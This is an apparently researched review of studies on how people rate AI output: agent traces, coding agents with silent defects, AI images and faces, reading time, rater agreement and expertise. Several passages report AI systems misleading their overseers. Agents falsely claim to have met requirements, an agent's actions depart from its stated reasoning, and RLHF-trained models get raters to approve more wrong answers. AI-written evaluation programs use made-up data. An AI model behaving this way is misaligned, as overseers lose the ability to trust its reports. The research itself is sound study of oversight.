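| Rejected a wrong result | 3.54 (13 judgments) | 4.23 (13 judgments) |

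Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants accepted two correct results that people using the ordinary trace had rejected. The new interface may also have affected how quickly participants caught errors.

Confidence also became less informative. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct result than when they accepted a wrong one, so giving more weight to confident ratings would have helped a developer somewhat. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so, as with AI faces, confidence was not a sign of accuracy.

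The ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence, as the researchers suggest. They had prepared the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so they ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. These ticks added no evidence to the trace, but they were much easier to see. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

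The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because each part of the comparison rests on so few judgments. The 12 participants each gave several judgments, and the intervals for wrong results do not appear to account for this. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. People who rate dozens of trajectories a day are unlikely to do this.

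### Defects that pass the tests

The web tasks had errors that the agent happened to make. Planting errors gives more control. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted them in a coding agent's code. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent's help. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the tests provided, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, an error that the visible checks do not reveal.

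One task was to add up a customer's charges, including approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied tests did not cover this, so the code passed. A participant could have exposed the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

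Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, and after the first round they saw how their solutions had done. They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Across tasks, the success rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refunds.

Handing in the code is a form of reliance on the agent, but participants' confidence ratings are the closest measure to a score of its work. Of the 43 ratings for solutions that still had a silent defect, 34 (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Learning how their earlier solutions had done did not significantly affect participants' confidence in the second round.

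Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. A developer could therefore use them to find items a particular rater had skimmed, but not to find the most careful raters.

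### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. They used the participants' messages to the agent, the code the participants ran and, where these were unclear, video from smart glasses.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
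| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it by this route | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by inspecting and editing the code by hand, bringing the total resolved to 28. The largest drop was from tasks where participants checked something to tasks where they checked something relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect.

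Of the 43 defects that remained, 34 were in tasks where the participant never produced evidence of the error. In five tasks, participants produced the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Viewers of AI faces, by contrast, noticed the relevant differences but misread them. Training people to interpret what they see might help with faces, but it would do little for someone who has not run the test that reveals a coding error.

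The improvement in the second round fits this explanation, because participants seem to have checked better without checking more often. They did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share in which they produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised it from 31% to 54%. Only the rises in recognition and resolution were statistically significant.

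Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of this difference must come from the time they spent correcting the defects they found.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only six people contributed to the lower figure, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

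If alertness simply faded, detection should have returned to its usual level, the 39% of silent defects that participants resolved when the defects came before a visible failure. Instead, it fell far below that. The paper also gives an overall rate of 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which corresponds to 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

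### Is a reasonable process like a realistic picture?

Raters might be more likely to believe an agent's result when its process looks reasonable, much as realistic pictures seem to make false headlines more believable. They can quickly see whether the steps make sense, but checking whether the result is right takes work.

Participants' explanations support the comparison, as does the low rate of error detection with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most. Experienced programmers seem to reason similarly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

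But an agent's process can be evidence of whether its answer is correct, in a way that a picture's realism is not. If a task depends on a particular fact and the agent never looked it up, its answer is probably a guess. Participants in the study of summaries used the process to catch errors as well as to excuse them. One rejected a result because the task required the agent to check whether a reviewer had a child, and it had not. Others found it hard to judge a result when the checklist separated it from the steps that led to it.

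People's explanations are also weak evidence of what influenced them. The same was true of participants' reports of using the guidance cards in the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues. Someone who accepts a result for no particular reason may well point to the process when the researcher asks why. The flowchart also left out details that readers needed to spot some errors, so they could have missed more errors even if the flowchart didn't persuade them of anything.

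The disagreement can be narrowed by asking how often wrong results also come from a process that looks reasonable. Let p be the share of an agent's results that are right, h the share of right results with a reasonable-looking process, and f the share of wrong results with one. Then:

P(right, given a reasonable process) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose half of an agent's results are right, and its process looks reasonable for 90% of the right results and 30% of the wrong ones. A result with a reasonable-looking process is then right 75% of the time, so the process helps a rater judge the result. If another agent is also right half the time but the figures are 98% and 90%, a result with a reasonable-looking process is right only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% for all its results. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same feature can be good evidence with one agent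 and almost none with another. Raters who learned to trust sensible plans when agents made crude mistakes could keep doing so after the mistakes became subtle.

Results from Min and colleagues suggest that current agents may be closer to the second case. They took recorded sessions in which an agent had behaved badly, stopped each one just before the bad step, and had nine leading AI models continue from there. On tests that required a correctly formed tool call, the models passed 67.9% of the time on average. On tests that required a check before going on, such as reading an error log before trying again, they passed 8.1% of the time. The researchers chose moments at which an agent had already gone wrong, so these are not everyday rates, and AI judges graded the responses. Someone reading the trace can see a correctly formed command, but a skipped check leaves no line in it. Several participants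 in the study of summaries asked to be shown what the agent had failed to find or had not tried.

The agent's commentary can also mislead raters. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 90 desktop tasks with hidden risks or contradictions and reported cases where an agent's actions departed from its stated reasoning. A rater who reads only the reasoning could then approve of steps the agent never took.

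A reasonable-looking process may therefore sway people rating agents as a realistic picture sways people rating images, but none of these experiments measured it as a bias. To estimate *b*, the weight of a surface feature, a researcher would have to vary how sensible the process looks while keeping the quality of the work the same, for instance by steering an agent to the same result along two routes. Similarly, the coding experiment can't show how much passing the tests reassured people, because all participants had to pass them before handing in their code, so there was no group without a pass for comparison.

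These studies also asked people to judge whether a result was right or to decide when to hand it in, rather than to choose the better of two agents, so they provide no preference coefficients for number of steps, speed or amount of commentary. Any of these could win an agent votes, as irrelevant citations seem to do for written answers, but we can't infer the size of such an effect from how many errors people miss.

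If such a bias exists, training could strengthen it. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired reviewers approve plans quickly, especially fluent ones. They argue that a developer who treats these approvals as signs of success will train agents to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, though they describe this as a potential loop. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object is an early case of the same problem.

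### Agreement between raters

Researchers often defend their ratings by having two people rate the same items and reporting how often they agree. Agreement can be very high when people rate records of an agent's actions. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 570 cases that test whether agents avoid unsafe steps in long tasks. Two people independently read the complete records of 216 runs and labelled each run safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. They agreed on 210 runs (97%).

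Chance explains little of this agreement. Judging by how the three AI models in the sample did on the whole test, roughly a third of the runs were safe. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time. Given that baseline, Cohen's kappa for the observed agreement would be above 0.9, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The raters checked each record against a criterion written for that case, which left little room for taste. In one case, a user asks the agent to book a row of theatre seats for "the product leads". The agent passes only if, before trying to book, it recognises that this phrase doesn't identify anyone and recognises other ambiguities in the request.

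Raters agreed less in the study by Min and colleagues, where two people examined each of 100 recorded cases. Both confirmed that the agent had shown the bad behaviour in question in 84 cases. They gave 179 positive answers out of 200, so they must have disagreed in 11 cases and both answered no in five. They therefore agreed in 89% of cases, but kappa is only about 0.4 because nearly all the answers were positive. The same people also judged whether another model's response to the situation was good enough to pass. A panel of AI judges agreed with them 81% of the time here, which Min and colleagues describe as comparable to the agreement between the two people. The raters complained mainly that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear.

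Raters thus seem to agree more when the question is precise than when it is broad. The two projects are only loosely comparable because they used different runs and raters, but the two questions that Min and colleagues asked about the same cases show the same pattern. It is hard to interpret an agreement rate without knowing which criterion the raters applied.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are unbiased, because raters who share a bias make the same errors. Two reviewers who approve any code that passes its tests will agree every time, and both will miss every defect the tests don't catch. A detailed criterion reduces this risk by directing both raters to the relevant step, but only for errors its author foresaw.

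The conditions of these audits also prevented some kinds of error. The agents tested by Chen and colleagues used simulated tools, so the record contained every effect of their actions. Reviewers of a real agent cannot be sure that the record is complete, as the participant with the wrong restaurant order found. In the study by Shayegani and colleagues, three of the researchers labelled 48 trajectories on tasks that their own team had designed. An AI judge, which had received a note on what to look for in each task, agreed with them 93.75% of the time. This is a good sign that the people and the judge applied the same expectations consistently, but other raters might not have had those expectations.

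Researchers can find a bias that raters share only if they know about some of the errors in advance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many reviewers catch. The coding experiment did this, and its 36 participants missed or failed to fix 43 of 71 planted defects. Comparing the participants only with one another would have shown that most were satisfied with the code.

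## How viewing time and the means to check change a rating

In the coding experiment, most of the silent defects that survived did so because participants never produced any evidence of them, and so had no reason to revise their first impression of the code. Any rating can be treated as a quick impression that the rater may or may not correct later. More time makes a correction possible, and so does a way to check whether the output is right. How much each helps depends on where the evidence of an error lies, which differs between pictures, written answers and agents' work.

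### Impressions formed in a tenth of a second

In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) ran five experiments in which people judged unfamiliar faces after seeing them for different lengths of time. Each experiment covered one trait: attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. Judgments made after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation for any trait.

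A high correlation means that the faces kept roughly the same ranking, but the average rating could still have changed. The correlation would stay high even if extra time made every face look slightly less trustworthy. *Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as also finding that beyond half a second, judgments are stable while confidence increases.

A longer look at a portrait provides no evidence of whether the person is trustworthy, so if synthetic faces seem more trustworthy at first glance, they will probably still seem so after a minute. A label may affect raters almost as early. In the EEG experiment on labelled faces, brain responses came within a fraction of a second, though the evidence for them was weak.

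### What a longer look adds

Authenticity judgments differ because an AI image can contain visible flaws, which a viewer may find by looking longer. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 visitors to a public website, who decided whether images were real or AI-generated. The results on viewing time come from the main phase, which had 37,568 visitors, 149 photographs and 450 AI images that the researchers had picked for realism from more than 3,000. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomized how long each image stayed on screen.

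| Time on screen | AI images judged correctly | Photographs judged correctly | Words an average reader covers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 4 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | no clear further gain | 40 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | no clear further gain | 79 |

If accuracy on photographs stayed at 77%, d′, which measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, rose from about 1.17 at one second to about 1.65 at 20 seconds. With "real" as the target response, c, which measures bias towards either answer, went from 0 to about 0.09. More time therefore improved discrimination, but there was almost no bias for it to remove.

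Accuracy on some images rose much more than the average. Viewers judged one AI picture of a group correctly 27% of the time after one second and 70% after 20 seconds. The share of AI images that most viewers got wrong fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds, and was no lower with unlimited time. These shares probably describe a harder subset of the images, because if viewers had scored below 50% on 43% of all the AI images, they would have needed nearly 90% on the rest to average 72%.

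Longer viewing helped most with objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy on images with such flaws improved by 18%, compared with 11% each for distorted anatomy and an artificial style. Viewers can notice a waxy face at a glance, but they have to search for a flaw in the strings of a tennis racket. Kamali and colleagues explain that impossible objects are often away from the main subject, and that a viewer has to know what the object should look like.

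The visitors had come to test themselves, so they used the extra seconds to look for flaws. A rater who only has to choose the better picture may use that time for something else. In the experiments on political speeches, people who were not asked about authenticity voiced suspicion about only a third of the fabricated videos.

One finding by Makowski and colleagues concerns the delay between two viewings of a face, which is easy to confuse with thinking time. They analysed data from 145 people, who first rated 109 faces on traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. The participants then read that about half the faces were AI-generated and saw them all again. In fact every face was a photograph, but people judged 44% of them fake. The longer the delay, the less sure people were when they judged a face real. The delay had no effect on whether they judged it real or fake (an odds ratio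 of 1.00).

Each face was on the screen for half a second both times, and people spent the gap on other faces, so nobody had longer to consider the one in question. The result therefore does not show that deliberation lowers confidence without changing anyone's mind. The researchers suggest that people remember a recently seen face better and find it more familiar, but acknowledge that familiarity should also have made people call the face real more often, which it did not.

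### Reading is slower than looking

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants (Brysbaert, 2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*). Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. A 400-word answer therefore takes about 101 seconds to read on average, and between 80 and 137 seconds for most people. At the average speed, reading two such answers to compare them takes over three minutes, not including any time spent checking them.

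People can form an impression of a face in a tenth of a second, but they need longer to read a sentence. Brysbaert quotes an estimate that a reader's eyes rest on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven or eight letters clearly. An average reader gets through a fifth of a 400-word answer in 20 seconds, the viewing time that produced most of the gain with AI images.

A rater can see many surface features of a text answer at once, such as its length, headings and number of links, but much of the evidence about its quality, such as a wrong date in the third paragraph, comes later. A rater who stops early therefore judges mostly by the surface features. This is inferred from reading speed, not from an experiment on ratings, but it suggests that a time limit in seconds means something quite different for text than for images. The share of the material that a rater can get through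 would be a better basis for comparison.

Some raters seem to stop reading early. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest rater to 418 for the slowest. Reading both stories takes 208 seconds at Brysbaert's average for fiction, 260 words a minute. To finish both in 108 seconds, the fastest rater would have had to read 500 words a minute, even without spending any time on scoring. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute.

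Leaving out the fastest rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones, so there is no sign that the fast scores were random. They may still have been wrong. Nobody knows the correct score for a story's psychological depth, and if fast and slow raters share a bias, removing any one of them will make little difference.

Sometimes the project sets the time limit. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) gave raters three minutes to compare an AI-written abstract with the original, and eight minutes to read sections of an academic article and judge the logic of an AI-written critique. Reading about 1,900 words at average speed would take the full eight minutes, leaving no time to think about them.

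### Is a slower judgment less biased?

Participants in the coding experiment spent longer on tasks where they caught the silent defect, but this doesn't show that slowing down helps raters catch errors. Finding an error can itself make a rater slow, because the rater then has to correct it. A rater may also be slow because the item is hard or because they were interrupted. Developers can't separate these causes using recorded rating times, so if they discard the fastest ratings, they are relying on a correlation that has several explanations.

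An experiment that varies the time available avoids this problem. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave people either enough time or too little, and let them use a language model at the start, at the end, throughout or not at all. People with enough time were better at evaluating what they read, including its relevance, trustworthiness and stance.

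Among the people with enough time, however, those who had the language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, while those without it scored 44.3%. People with early access scored 37.7%, and those with late access scored 39.0%. The paper advises caution because the effect was modest. It suggests that people with constant access relied on the model and paid less attention to how credible the sources were. If so, extra time helps only when people use it to examine the material themselves.

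Both this experiment and the one on AI images measured accuracy, not rating bias. In the model of a rating as a sum, more time might increase the weight of quality without changing the weight of polish. In that model's invented example of written explanations, polish earned 0.3 points and each correct claim earned 0.15, so polish was worth two correct claims. If a longer look doubled the weight of a correct claim to 0.3, polish would be worth only one. The bias would be smaller relative to quality, but a polished explanation would still score 0.3 points higher than an equally correct unpolished one.

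Slower ratings can be less biased on one measure but not on another. For perceived trustworthiness in faces, they seem to be no less biased on either, because looking at a picture for longer can't reveal whether the person is trustworthy.

### What the experimenter knows and what the rater can find out

An experimenter may know the quality or origin of an output when the raters cannot find it out. Kamali and colleagues confirmed that their photographs were real by looking up who took each one, when, and who published it, but the visitors had only the image. Visitors could sometimes prove that a picture was AI-made by finding an impossible hand, but the absence of one didn't prove that a photograph was real. Before the researchers excluded the easiest images, accuracy reached 99% on some AI images but never went above 92% on a photograph.

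Verifiability is how easily and reliably a rater can find out whether an output is correct. A portrait's origin is usually hard to verify from the portrait alone. A factual claim in a written answer is often easy to look up, though checking an answer with thirty claims takes a while. With an agent, the rater can often inspect the end state directly, for example by opening the shopping basket or running the program.

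Checking an agent's process takes far longer than inspecting the end state. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of 20 agents whose execution traces averaged 145 events. At five seconds per event, a rater would need about 12 minutes to check a trace of average length and about half an hour for the longest traces, which had over 350 events.

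How much a rater can check also varies within a medium, because it depends on what they are judging. Raters can compare a picture of a public building with other pictures of it, but they cannot look up whether a story is moving. Findings about checking are therefore more likely to transfer between tasks that allow the same kind of check than between tasks that only share a medium.

### When checking corrects an impression

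A simple formula separates the opportunity to check from its use:

P(accepting a wrong output) = a × (1 − k × s)

Here a is the chance that the first impression is good enough for acceptance, k is the chance that the rater checks, and s is the chance that a check reveals the error. (In the earlier model of a rating, a stood for the weight of quality.) The rater therefore checks and finds the error with probability k × s, and otherwise the first impression stands. The numbers in the table are invented.

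| Invented example | a | k | s | Wrong outputs accepted | If every rater checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait: is it a photograph? | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 55% | 54% |
| Written answer: are the facts right? | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 42% | 24% |
| Agent's work: is the order correct? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 55% | 6% |

Raters accept the same share of wrong outputs in both cases, but for different reasons. Nearly everyone examines the portrait closely but rarely finds anything, while hardly anyone checks the agent's order, where a look would almost always expose the mistake. If nobody checked, raters would accept 60% in every row, however easy the order was to verify. The right remedy depends on whether raters rarely check or their checks rarely find mistakes. Making checks compulsory would remove most of the errors with the agent, but asking people to look harder would do next to nothing for the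 portraits.

The formula also shows how checking can reduce a rating bias. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters accept a wrong answer on first impression 50% of the time when it is plain and 60% when it is polished, a bias of 10 percentage points. If half the raters check and a check reveals the error 80% of the time, acceptance falls to 30% and 36%, and the bias shrinks to 6 points.

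That assumes people check both versions equally often, but a polished answer may give them less reason to check. If 30% of raters check the polished answer while 50% still check the plain one, they accept the polished answer 46% of the time. The bias is then 16 points, more than with no checking at all, although raters accept fewer wrong answers of both kinds. A developer who provides a search tool and sees the error rate fall could therefore have strengthened the preference for polish without noticing.

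This idea is consistent with two findings: raters overlooked repetition in confident answers, and participants in the coding experiment became more alert only briefly after a visible failure. Neither experiment recorded how often people checked a polished and a plain version of the same work, so how often this happens would have to be measured.

The model assumes that a rater who discovers an error rejects the output, but some participants in the web-agent studies noticed an error and accepted the result anyway. It also leaves out checks that mislead a rater into accepting an output that had looked bad.

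### How much a check reveals

The coding experiment gives rough values for k and s. Participants did extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and recognised the defect in 30, so k was about 0.92 and s about 0.46. Extra checks in all 71 tasks would have raised the number of recognised defects only to about 33, while better checks could have raised it far more.

Automating the checks doesn't guarantee a high s either. Zhou and colleagues had AI coding assistants write evaluation programs for the 20 agents, each under two sets of requirements. Under the weakest approach, the program ran and produced meaningful results at the first attempt in 7 of 40 cases (17.5%). With the researchers' own system, which gives the assistant instructions and templates for evaluating agents, this rose to 26 of 40 (65%).

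Some of the failed programs ran without an error message but gave a constant score or used made-up data in place of the agent's real output. Others took the agent's own answer as the correct one. Such a check has s = 0, because its result would be the same whatever the agent did. It could still reassure a reviewer who sees only that the evaluation ran.

Training can also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each computer program. Training barely improved the models at either task, but the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3 percentage points on the programs.

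The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which take an average reader nearly 16 minutes. In the three minutes allowed, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage or search it for the relevant lines. All the raters worked under a time limit, so the experiment didn't measure how much of the increase would have disappeared with more time.

For the programs, the quality of the checks probably also mattered. Raters could run their own tests, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the researchers used about 34 to determine correctness. The researchers then trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. This training rewards the model only for getting simple cases right, which would lower s for a rater who tries only simple cases.

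Wen and colleagues used small models built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, so their figures are a poor estimate for current systems. In the more recent experiments with web agents, people spent an average of more than three minutes on each result and still missed about half of the wrong ones. Those experiments did not compare agents before and after training on human ratings, so they do not measure how much of the problem came from the training.

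## What expert raters do differently

Whether a check reveals an error depends partly on what the rater knows, and three kinds of expertise could matter. A rater may know the subject, as a chemist does when rating a chemistry answer. A rater may know the medium, as a novelist knows prose or a photographer knows pictures. Or a rater may be familiar with AI output and recognise its typical patterns. One person can have all three, and many studies of "experts" don't separate them. In the coding experiment, for example, beginners detected silent defects in 17% of their tasks and advanced programmers in 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the advanced programmers may also have known coding agents better.

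### Researchers voting on answers in their field

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better of two AI answers with citations. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site has collected 20,832 votes. Zhao and colleagues analysed these votes with much the same statistical model that the Search Arena team used for its public site, which takes questions that need a web search.

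| Feature | Preference coefficient, SciArena | Preference coefficient, Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.285 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) | 0.273 |

The largest difference is in irrelevant citations, which seem to win votes on Search Arena and lose them on SciArena. However, SciArena counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, while Search Arena counted them separately. SciArena's combined coefficient could be negative because researchers strongly disliked contradicting citations, even if they didn't mind irrelevant ones.

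Length had less than half as much weight on SciArena as on Search Arena, and less than on two other public sites, where its coefficients were 0.25 and 0.27. But supporting citations also had less weight on SciArena. Length had about 0.9 times the weight of supporting citations on SciArena and about 1.2 times on Search Arena, so the researchers' priorities differed less from the public's than the raw length coefficients suggest. Any comparison of coefficients between platforms is rough, including this one.

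These differences can't be credited to expertise alone, because the two sites also had different voters, questions and instructions, and SciArena's answers were unusually uniform. Zhao and colleagues gave both AI models the same 30 passages from the literature, told them to write plain text, and used another model to make the formatting consistent. The first 102 voters had used AI literature tools before, so they knew something about AI output as well as the subject.

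### Fewer citations, more sources

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which 31 PhD-level annotators judged answers to scientific questions. Raters in both projects could open the cited sources. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer in that feature rose by one standard deviation.

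| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

It may seem odd that raters liked diverse sources but disliked additional citations. The explanation probably lies in how Hou and colleagues measured diversity, which was by the formula

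diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites the same four sources twice each has twice as many citations but also a diversity of 2. Because the analysis holds diversity constant, the negative coefficient for number of citations mostly describes how raters responded to repeated citations of the same sources. This could also explain why Zhao and colleagues, who did not adjust for diversity, found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations on the same site.

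A mismatch is a citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, or the reverse. A rater can notice one without opening any source, so the penalty for mismatches doesn't show that the PhD raters checked whether sources supported the claims. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can judge citations lazily.

The length results are the best evidence against a simple effect of expertise. SciArena voters showed no reliable preference for longer answers once the analysis adjusted for citations and content, but ResearchQA raters, who were also experts, showed a large one. The two expert groups differ by over 20 percentage points, whereas the gap between the SciArena and Search Arena length coefficients corresponds to only about 5 points when two answers are otherwise evenly matched.

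The ResearchQA figure may exaggerate the bias, though. All 169 comparisons were between the same two AI models, and the analysis didn't adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, some of the 21.4 points would reflect quality. Hou and colleagues also stress that all these coefficients are correlations.

### Trained writers and general readers

A fairer test of expertise gives experts and non-experts the same outputs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did this with 28 people trained in creative writing at leading US graduate programmes and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Each comparison paired an excerpt by a trained writer with one by an AI model, both imitating the same well-known author in up to 450 words. Neither group knew which excerpt was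 by the AI.

The researchers generated the AI excerpts either by prompting models with instructions and examples or by fine-tuning ChatGPT on an author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won, converted from the published odds ratios.

| Judgment and method | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
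| Closeness to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. On quality, the trained writers chose the human excerpt about 2.8 times as often as the prompted AI's.

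That is still a large difference from the general readers, who slightly preferred the AI. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would learn to give higher scores to prose that the trained writers disliked.

It is less clear which group was biased, since there is no correct rating for a literary excerpt. The trained writers marked down prompted AI excerpts that an automatic detector rated as more obviously AI-written, and the general readers did not. The trained writers may have noticed real faults, such as clichés, that the general readers overlooked, in which case expertise made their ratings depend more on quality. Or they may have recognised the excerpts as AI-written and disliked them for that reason, which would be a bias.

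The detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers preferred the fine-tuned AI excerpts by a small margin. Fine-tuning could have removed the faults, the signs of AI, or both, so this result does not show which the writers were responding to. For prompted excerpts, measured features of style, mainly clichés, explained only 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the trained writers' choices.

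The trained writers who judged the excerpts had also written the human ones, although none judged their own. They may therefore have favoured writing that followed the conventions they had all learned. They agreed with one another about the quality of prompted excerpts much more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41, against 0.08), but shared training could produce that agreement even if their standards were no better.

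### People used to AI text

Experience with AI output seems to make the largest difference to authenticity judgments. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether people could tell if non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or by AI. Five participants often used language models for writing tasks such as editing. On a first set of 60 articles, they identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones as AI. Four participants who never used language models, or used them only for other tasks, identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabelled more than half of the human ones. These averages give a d′ of about 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others.

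The inexperienced participants misread cues in the text rather than simply overlooking them. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused. They also took grammatical sentences as a sign of a human writer, although the human articles contained more grammatical errors. People made a similar mistake with AI faces, when they noticed real differences but misread them. The frequent users had received no feedback during the study, so ordinary experience may be enough to correct such misreadings in text.

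The sample is very small. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer, and all four then did well, which is encouraging. But they used AI for jobs such as copywriting, so they probably also knew the medium better than most people, and the study can't fully separate that knowledge from their experience with AI.

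Experience may also go out of date. One frequent user caught over 86% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 16.7% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro and none when they told that model to write more like a human. This person had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. The other four remained accurate, and the group's majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. All the models in the study are now old, so the same people might do worse on text from current models.

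### Specialists looking at images

Familiarity with AI output seems to help raters more with text than knowledge of the medium helps them with images. Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, showed 24 AI images and eight human-made ones to 71 visual professionals, such as photographers and designers, and 90 other people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested four radiologists on 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones from two recent image generators. In the table, "real" or "human-made" is the answer of interest.

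| Raters | Real images judged real | AI images judged real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual professionals | 82.6% | 37.9% | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| Other participants, same images | 74.9% | 39.7% | 0.93 | −0.20 |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 92.4% | 55.0% | 1.31 | −0.78 |

The visual professionals were somewhat better at telling the images apart, but they were also slightly more inclined to answer "human-made". Most of their advantage came from the only eight human-made images, so one or two familiar-looking photographs could account for much of it.

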